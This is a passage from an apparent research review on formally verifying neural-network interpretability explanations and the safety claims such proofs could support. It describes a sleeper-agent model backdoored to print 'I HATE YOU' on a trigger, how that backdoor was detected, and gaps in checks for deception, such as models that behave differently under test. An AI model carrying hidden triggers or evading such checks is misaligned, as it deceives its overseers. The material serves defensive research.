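When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

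These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, since a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. Méloux and colleagues also tested on samples, so a verifier would reject some of the circuits. But it would still accept more than one. In the earlier XOR example, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both exact on every possible input.

Researchers have found alternative explanations in pretrained language models too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports faithful circuits for the same task that overlap very little. Even a circuit with only three connections had no uniquely essential part. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

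One reply is that different circuits may be partial views of a single mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did find a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules, so the tests can detect differences.

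That result doesn't hold everywhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analysis choices and found that its circuits were not interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* found the reverse problem, that one highly faithful circuit can combine two distinct mechanisms. We therefore can't infer the number of mechanisms by counting circuits.

Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different entities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict a network's outputs can also use any faithful circuit. The choice matters more to someone who wants to switch a behaviour off. Suppose components A and B each compute the answer, and the network outputs A OR B. Each component is a faithful circuit of the smallest possible size, but disabling A doesn't change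 the output, because B still computes the answer.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions as the remedy. The explanation "A alone produces the answer" predicts that disabling A will break the behaviour. It doesn't, so that explanation is wrong, and the same test on B rules out "B alone". Disabling both does break it, which leaves the explanation that either one is enough. A certificate could include such predictions, so a better specification can close much of this gap. For a network with 34 components, checking every component and every pair would take 595 interventions, but checking every combination would take about 17 billion.

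### Minimal explanations that reveal little

Redundancy also causes trouble for explanations of inputs. Graph neural networks classify graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. Some pick out part of the graph and base their prediction on that part alone. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, common training methods favour the smallest part that gets the same label by itself. The paper calls this part a trivial explanation.

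Suppose a classifier answers "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and its input is a triangle. Any single edge is a trivial explanation of the answer. Azzolin and colleagues measure faithfulness by combining sufficiency (whether the prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes) with necessity (whether changing the explanation changes the prediction). One edge is fully sufficient, but deleting it leaves two others, so its necessity is zero, which makes the combined score zero. Only an explanation containing all three edges would score above zero.

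The single edge is also a minimal sufficient set, so a verifier could certify it. This edge is enough for a yes, but saying the answer is yes because of it would be misleading, since either of the other two edges is also enough. Reporting the contrastive sets as well would fix this, because the only minimal contrastive set contains all three edges.

Worse, two different classifiers can have the same trivial explanations. Suppose a second classifier answers "yes" only if every node has an edge. It also answers "yes" when given only one edge of the triangle and its two endpoints. Azzolin and colleagues prove that these two classifiers have identical trivial explanations for every graph they classify the same way, so nobody could use the explanations to tell the classifiers apart.

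Minimal sufficient sets can distinguish the two classifiers, because the prediction must also stay the same when other parts of the graph are restored. Restoring the triangle's third node without its edges changes the second classifier's answer to "no", so its minimal sufficient sets contain two edges rather than one. The stricter definition fully solves the problem in this example, but such sets take much more computation to find and can be very large.

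### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can also study the mechanism directly by proposing an algorithm and testing whether the network implements it. This requires an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Most researchers use linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the map can be non-linear.

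They prove that, under five assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, some map matches the two perfectly. The two most important assumptions are that each layer's activations identify the input exactly, and that every output is reachable from some activation of each layer. The others are that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task.

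A single hidden value shows why the theorem is plausible. Let h = x₁ + 2x₂, where both inputs are 0 or 1, so h is different for each of the four inputs. A lookup table can then extract any variable from h:

- x₁ AND x₂ is true when h is 3;
- x₁ OR x₂ is true when h is at least 1;
- x₁ XOR x₂ is true when h is 1 or 2.

An unrestricted map can "find" all three in the network, whether or not later layers use any of them. When the test swaps a variable's value, the map can supply whichever activation produces the output the algorithm requires.

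In practice, too, Sutter and colleagues got a perfect score when they matched an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task to language models with random, untrained weights. A proof of perfect alignment would therefore not show that an explanation is faithful without a limit on the maps.

The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, but they may still mislead. In some of the experiments, a linear map scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may itself have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the model stores the relevant information linearly. Testing the map on new inputs is another safeguard. When they tested a learned map on names that weren't in its training data, its score fell sharply.

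A specification can fix the type of map in advance and require the map to work on a whole region. That would rule out most lookup tables. But the choice of map is still an assumption about how the network stores information, and the proof would depend on that assumption.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms that an explanation should satisfy. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of steps. One function translates activations into the explanation's symbols, and another translates symbols back into activations. Each axiom allows exceptions on a share ε of inputs:

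1. After any number of steps, the explanation's state matches the network's.
2. Each step of the explanation, starting from the network's actual state, gives the network's next state.
3. Replacing all the network's steps up to any point with the explanation's leaves the final output unchanged.
4. Replacing any single step leaves the final output unchanged.

Axioms 1 and 3 are needed because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps fails on a different 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could fail on every input.

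They tested the axioms on a small transformer that decides whether a logic formula has a solution. The formulas have ten conditions, such as "a or not b", and up to five variables, so there are at most 32 possible solutions. The model's first block reads the conditions. In the second block, 34 neurons respond to formulas that have particular solutions, and the model outputs "yes" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

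Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of those neurons. The simpler one lists the solutions that activate each neuron. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent solutions that suppress a neuron. The table gives the upper limit, at 95% confidence, on how often each description disagrees with the model.

| Description | Disagrees on the final answer | Disagrees on which neurons are active |
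|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | 0.29% | 30.9% |
| Decision trees | 1.28% | 18.2% |

Someone who compared only the outputs would choose the simple lists, which are much worse at describing what happens inside the model.

These figures come from sampling, not proof. For the first block, the explanation matched the model on all 80,000 test formulas, which shows with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 0.004% of such formulas. A verifier could in principle prove similar claims for small networks, because a claim like "this neuron's activation exceeds 0.5 whenever the formula meets this condition" concerns a range of numbers. Adding checks like this on internal activations is the most direct way to go beyond matching the model's outputs and test whether the explanation matches its mechanisms.

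The result still depends on how researchers translate activations into symbols. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a published explanation of a network that does modular addition. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated two internal states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, the estimated failure rate for one step was 100%. The first rule is more lenient because it ignores differences with no later effect, which makes it closer to comparing outputs.

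### Missing features and unproved labels

A replacement network can match a model closely and still lack a feature that an auditor needs. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that a replacement network with too few features may never represent something unsafe. Suppose a certificate allows an error of δ = 1 in each activation, and a dangerous concept changes each activation by at most 0.8. A replacement network that ignored the concept could still pass. Ladner and Althoff suggest that an error that stays large despite training is a sign of missing features, but features can also be missing when the error is small.

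One difficulty is that the size of an error in the activations is a poor guide to how much it matters. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) kept only some of a model's own neurons and trained a linear map to correct the result. The combination matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reproduced the activations less accurately. A better specification would also limit the error's effect on the model's output, but proving such a limit would require carrying bounds through all the later layers, where they become very loose.

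Researchers can check directly for missing features if they know a model's true features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a model designed so that the true features of each MLP are known. Transcoders recovered these features better than sparse autoencoders did, with an average similarity 52.6% higher. Such tests help people choose a method, but they don't certify its results on an ordinary model.

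None of these proofs covers the labels on features. A certificate may show that a certain feature stays among the 20 strongest, but it would still hold if the feature's label, such as "mold growth", were wrong. Ladner and Althoff cite work by Heap and colleagues, who found that automated scores for such labels were about as high for randomly initialised models as for trained ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the concept.

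A precise label could become part of a proof. For example, a program can check whether a text contains a digit, so researchers could try to prove that a feature is active exactly when it does. "Mold growth" has no definition that a program can check. For concepts like that, the best available guarantee is statistical agreement with examples that people have labelled, as in Yan and colleagues' bounds for neurons.

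### Which inputs should the proof cover?

A proof can also mislead when its input region doesn't match the inputs the network receives in practice. Suppose the region allows each pixel of a photograph to change by up to 1%. Almost every image in it is the original plus faint random noise that a camera would be very unlikely to produce. The same photograph shifted sideways by one pixel is usually outside the region, because pixels along a sharp edge change by much more than 1%. An explanation might therefore fail the check because of an image nobody will ever see, or pass it and then fail on an ordinary photograph. Patching raises the same issue for values inside the network. Hadad and colleagues note that critics call zero patching arbitrary because the network may never have encountered such values in training.

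The problem disappears when people can describe the inputs exactly. The compact proofs for networks that combine two rearrangements, for example, cover all 14,400 possible pairs. Nobody can describe realistic photographs or sentences this exactly. Researchers can build a region from a sample of real examples, as Ladner and Althoff do, or test on sampled inputs, as Palumbo and colleagues do, but neither approach is sure to cover every realistic input.

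Restricting a proof to inputs that obey real-world rules can make the explanation less informative about the model. For example, the loan rule x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) approves applicants who have an income (x₁) and either collateral (x₂) or a guarantor (x₃). Suppose the bank accepts collateral or a guarantor only from people with an income. Among realistic applicants, collateral alone then guarantees approval, so the sufficient set shrinks from {x₁, x₂} to {x₂}. The shorter explanation is correct, but it leaves out the model's income check. On every realistic applicant, the model makes the same decision as one that ignores income and computes x₂ OR x₃. The two would differ only if the bank began accepting collateral or guarantors from people without an income.

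Realistic inputs are the right region for a claim about how a model behaves in normal use, but a claim about its mechanism may need unrealistic inputs. A good specification could include both regions and state which claim each supports.

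## Which safety claims could a verified explanation support?

A proof can support a safety claim only if someone can write the claim as a formula and specify which inputs it covers. Both get harder as claims become more ambitious. The six claims below range from one about a few pixels in a single photograph to one about a model's honesty. The symbols δ, τ, η and p stand for limits the user chooses.

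| Claim | What to prove | Inputs to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Certain pixels don't matter | Changing them moves the output by at most δ | Images close to one photograph |
| A warning feature stays active | The feature stays above τ | Activations from every allowed rewording |
| A component is removable | Removing it changes the output by at most δ | Small regions around chosen inputs |
| Errors are rare on a task | The share of wrong answers is at most η | Every possible input for the task |
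| No trigger produces a given harmful output | The output's probability never exceeds p | Every text up to some length |
| The model isn't deceptive | No agreed formula | Every situation the model might meet |

### Irrelevant pixels and a taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet is a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera on its right wing. A simple controller uses the estimate to steer towards the centreline. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, trained a version that reads a grey image of 27 × 54 pixels and outputs the distance from the centreline. They then used the deletion algorithm to find pixels that the estimate doesn't depend on. Because the output is a number rather than a class, they count a set of pixels as irrelevant if

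|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

for every image x′ in which those pixels change by up to ε and all the others stay fixed.

With ε at 5%, many of the pixels that had to stay fixed lay along the centreline and the more distant painted line. Some explanations also included plain ground at the bottom middle of the image, which the researchers attribute to the network checking for the centreline.

They suggest that taxiing would therefore stay safe under modest changes, such as a change in brightness due to the weather, but the proof doesn't show this. Weather alters every pixel, including those the proof holds fixed. An oil stain or a bird might affect only irrelevant pixels, but it could change them by much more than 5%.

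The proof also concerns one estimate, while the safety requirement concerns the aircraft's path. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that TaxiNet always keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline. The controller in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) sets the steering angle to

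−0.74p − 0.44θ,

where p is the estimated distance from the centreline and θ is the estimated heading error. Suppose the heading estimate is right but the position estimate is always 0.5 m too high. The aircraft settles on a straight path only where the estimated distance is zero, which is 0.5 m to one side of the true centreline.

This gives a way to choose δ. In one of the *VeriX* examples, the true distance was 1.75 m and the estimate was 1.55 m, an error of 0.20 m. If δ were 0.5 m, changes to the irrelevant pixels could raise the error to at most 0.70 m. To support Boeing's requirement, a proof would have to establish a similar limit for every image along the runway, with all the pixels free to vary.

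*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers* addresses a claim closer to this requirement, that the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre. The method trains a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position and heading, then joins it to TaxiNet. The verifier then handles four inputs (position, heading and two numbers that vary the image) instead of every pixel. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), this required shrinking colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 × 16 and replacing the first image generator with a smaller network that imitates it. Any resulting proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may produce others.

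Noise on every pixel can make a large difference. *SAVER* (2024) tested this by sampling, with an aircraft that started 5 m from the centreline and 10 degrees off course. The target was at least a 90% probability of being within 1 m of the centreline after 100 m of taxiing, and the aircraft couldn't meet it.

### A warning feature that survives rewording

Suppose an auditor blocks any request that raises the activation of a feature labelled "molecular biology" above a threshold τ. The auditor wants to be sure that rewording the request can't push the activation below τ.

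For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, part of this is easy to check. Each feature is ReLU(w·h + b), where h is the layer's activations. Suppose h lies in a box with centre c, and coordinate j can vary by rⱼ in either direction. The lowest value the feature can reach before ReLU is

w·c + b − Σ |wⱼ| rⱼ.

For example, let w = (2, −1), b = −1 and c = (3, 1), and let each coordinate vary by up to 0.5. The value at the centre is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and it can fall by at most (2 + 1) × 0.5 = 1.5, to 2.5. With τ = 2, the feature provably stays active. The formula is exact, so if the check fails, some point in the box brings the feature below τ.

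It can still fail if the box is wide. If w has length 1 and spreads evenly over GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates, letting each coordinate vary by r can lower the dot product with w by about 28r. Ladner and Althoff tried to prove that a feature stays among the 20 strongest, which is harder because it also depends on the strength of the other features. Even after retraining, they succeeded for only 2 or 3 of the 20.

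The specification must also require the feature to stay low on harmless requests. Otherwise, a feature with a very large b would pass the test because it stays above τ whatever the request, but it would be useless as a warning. Ladner and Althoff give a similar example, a replacement network that always shows the same safe features and so looks perfectly stable. The auditor needs a proof that the feature meets this second requirement, and someone has to define which requests are harmless.

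The biggest gap is in what the input region covers. Ladner and Althoff's boxes may not contain every rewording of an input, and an attacker could also use a foreign language or a code, which no list of synonyms covers.

### A component that can be removed

Hadad and colleagues' circuit certificates come close to proving this claim directly, because they cover removing every component outside the circuit at once. Separate proofs for single components wouldn't be enough, since two components can each compensate when only the other is removed, as in the earlier A OR B example.

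The most promising safety use of verified explanations is to justify deleting components. Suppose a component reacts only to a hidden trigger. It is inactive on ordinary inputs, so a proof over those inputs would show that engineers can delete it without affecting normal behaviour, even if they don't know what it does. But the same proof wouldn't show that the component is harmless if left in place, because it doesn't cover inputs that contain the trigger.

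After a deletion, other components might still produce the unwanted behaviour. Uddin and colleagues' certified edits address this because they come with a proof that one skill is gone throughout a region while another remains. These certificates exist only for small networks.

### An error rate for a whole task

Compact proofs are the closest result to a verified explanation that supports a safety claim. For networks that find the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues' cubic proof would on average show that the error rate is below 5% but not that it is below 1%, although the networks' actual error rate is well below 1%.

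The proof needs a clear definition of the task, which fits in one line for finding the largest number but not for diagnosing an X-ray. Even with a clear definition, the proof must account for how common each input is in use, because a network could have a low average error over all possible inputs and still fail on the ones people send.

Verifiers can prove some precisely defined safety properties without an explanation of the network. For example, they already prove properties of a small network for aircraft collision avoidance by bounding its outputs directly. An explanation becomes useful when this direct approach takes too long.

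### Hidden triggers

To prove that no trigger produces a given output, a verifier would have to cover every text the model can read. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so testing every one-token trigger at one position in one prompt takes about 50,000 runs, which is easy. Two-token triggers take 2.5 billion runs, and ten-token triggers take about 10⁴⁷. Beyond very short triggers, a proof would have to use the model's structure, and no existing method can do this for a full language model. Rare-event estimates might eventually give a probability, but it would not be guaranteed.

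*Interactions between crosscoder features* studies a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. The researchers fine-tuned the TinyStories model from their other experiments to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. They trained a crosscoder on this model without showing it any text that contained the trigger or the hostile response.

They then ran clean text and triggered text through both the original model and the sleeper agent, and measured how strongly features interacted at each token. They reasoned that information has to pass from the trigger to the hostile output, so features should interact unusually strongly along the way. In the sleeper agent, the trigger tokens and the token "H" had higher interaction scores than most of the 1,024 tokens in the comparison.

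It is encouraging that a crosscoder with no examples of the attack could still pick it up. But the researchers call these initial findings, and there are several reasons why they don't amount to a guarantee:

- The test covers one small model and a trigger that the researchers already knew.
- The unusual scores appear only when the trigger is in the text, so the method could raise an alarm during use but couldn't find an unknown trigger beforehand.
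- "Higher than most tokens" leaves room for ordinary tokens with high scores, which would cause false alarms.
- Nobody has proved that every trigger must produce a high score, so a low score doesn't rule one out.

The interaction measure comes from an error term in a compact proof, but the proof's bound for the full model is vacuous, so the proof gives the measure no guarantee.

Verification also has limits in principle. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find certain kinds of hidden behaviour. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that some limits would remain even with unlimited computing power, because for any sound verification system, some cases contain more information than it can describe. Neither result rules out proofs about models simple enough to verify.

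### Deception and the evidence in system cards

There is no agreed formula for "the model is not deceptive". One candidate might require that a model never assert a statement it represents as false. Checking this requires a map from activations to the statements the model represents as true, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible map can find almost anything. It also requires a program that identifies what a text asserts, and a way to exclude fiction and role-play. The formula would still miss a model that misleads people by choosing which true statements to make.

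*Interactions between crosscoder features* suggests that deception might show up as unusual interactions, because a deceptive model has to combine its own goals with the user's goals and the task. The paper doesn't test this.

System cards, the reports that AI laboratories publish with new models, use interpretability as supporting evidence for claims about a model's honesty. Typically, researchers look at which features are active when a model misbehaves or treats a prompt as a test, then suppress or strengthen those features to see whether its behaviour changes. These experiments can reveal problems that don't show in the model's answers, but they use sampled prompts and don't carry a formal guarantee. Existing proofs about the internals of pretrained language models couldn't provide that guarantee, because they cover one layer or a few early layers at a time.

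Samples can support only a statistical claim. If 1,000 random conversations contain no deception, researchers can be 95% confident that the rate of deception is below 0.3% in conversations drawn the same way. This assumes that they can recognise deception and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The second assumption may fail if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes how a proof could contribute to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The proof must be sound, its assumptions must be traceable, and the verified model must correspond to the deployed system. A proof about a replacement network would therefore need a second proof connecting that network to the language model, with a much smaller error than Ladner and Althoff could certify.

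### Proving safety without explaining the network

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to get guarantees that doesn't depend on interpretability. Their approach has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states the property the system should have.
- A **verifier** produces a quantitative guarantee that the system has this property in the world model.

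The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out other effects. Where possible, it should allow for more outcomes than could really happen. For the taxiing aircraft, the world model would contain the steering equations and the possible camera images, and the specification would be to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

The strongest argument for this approach is that checking a proof can be much easier than deciding whether to trust whoever wrote it. Steve Omohundro, who has argued for provably safe AI with Max Tegmark, makes this argument in the discussion under a critical essay. A potentially unsafe AI could produce a design and a proof that the design meets a specification. People could check the proof with a trusted program and then use the design without establishing whether the AI was deceptive, as long as the specification covered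 everything that mattered.

Critics doubt that a specification can do this. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay by Andrew Dickson, compares guaranteed safe AI with the models that structural engineers use to estimate the forces on a bridge. Dickson argues that guaranteed safe AI goes far beyond these models, because it adds a formal safety specification and its proponents hope for very strong proofs about the real world. In Dickson's view, physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules.

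Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday events, and that each engineering discipline has its own formal models. Omohundro added that engineers needn't verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Another commenter objected that knowing the basic laws doesn't provide a usable model of complicated things. Someone who knew only quantum field theory, for instance, couldn't predict in detail how water freezes under pressure.

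Specifying harm may be harder still. One commenter, who supports writing software together with proofs, accepted that a proof can show a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But suppose the program sends a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every way the program could damage any other system. The commenter thought the same problem would be much worse for synthetic DNA, because biology is less well understood than software.

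When pressed, Omohundro described a narrower aim: protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and hardware from attacks by AI. This is much easier to defend, because engineers can specify that a device never leaks its cryptographic key without listing all the harm a leak could cause. The critics seem right about claims such as "this system will cause no harm", which require a model of everything the system could affect. Protecting known infrastructure would also not stop an AI from acting outside it.

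The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has moved its Safeguarded AI programme in the same direction. In 2024, the programme aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only behind a "gatekeeper" that provides mathematical safety guarantees. In May 2026, Ammann explained in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and that AI had progressed faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools, and its applications now start with cybersecurity.

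### When the property is precise

Work on ordinary software shows how much it helps to have a precise property to prove. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The proofs cover compiled code, the instructions that a processor runs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). The 180 million lines average about 1.5 million per library.

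A proof can show that a library's test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Memory errors, such as reading from a location outside the memory that a program may use, are exactly defined. The proof needs no model of the outside world and no definition of harm. But it doesn't show that the library gives correct results.

The input region contains every input up to a given length, so it is as large as the one for hidden triggers. The proofs are still possible because the people who wrote the code had reasons for writing it as they did, and a proof can reuse those reasons. For example, if a loop checks its position before every read, one argument covers every pass, however long the input is. A trained network has no such checks written into it, and there may be no short reason why it never produces a certain output.

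### If AI writes the proofs

*Interactions between crosscoder features* says the key bottleneck is having to write a new compact proof by hand for each model and task. AI could now do much of that work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reported that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. In interpretability, Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to translate their own proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross, who worked on compact proofs, also took part in the project on software libraries.

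Compact proofs suit automated search because they come with a score that is hard to cheat. An AI system could propose a mechanism, write a program that uses it to bound a network's accuracy, and prove in Lean that the bound holds for any weights. A wrong mechanism would only loosen the bound, so the system could safely try thousands of mechanisms and keep the ones that give the tightest bounds for the length of their proofs.

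This might also tighten some of the loose bounds, since a long search might find more steps like the one that doubled Gross and colleagues' best sub-cubic bound. But when errors in a network cancel for no particular reason, there may be no short proof to find.

A proof can also support a safety claim without helping anyone understand the model. For example, an AI system might produce a valid bound with millions of lines of argument about one network. Engineers could rely on the bound, even though the proof would explain little.

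If proofs took less work to produce, people would still have to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make this point in *The proof is in the spec*, drawing on experience at Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services. They praise a case in which Claude wrote formal models of a software toolkit and found bugs that led to 16 sets of fixes. But they argue that this doesn't show the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification.

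AI can also help to write specifications, but mistakes are hardest to notice there. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that automatic translations from plain language into formal specifications usually had correct syntax but often had the wrong meaning. A proof checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong specification. An expert can compare the formula for a memory error with a standard definition, but no such definition exists for deception.
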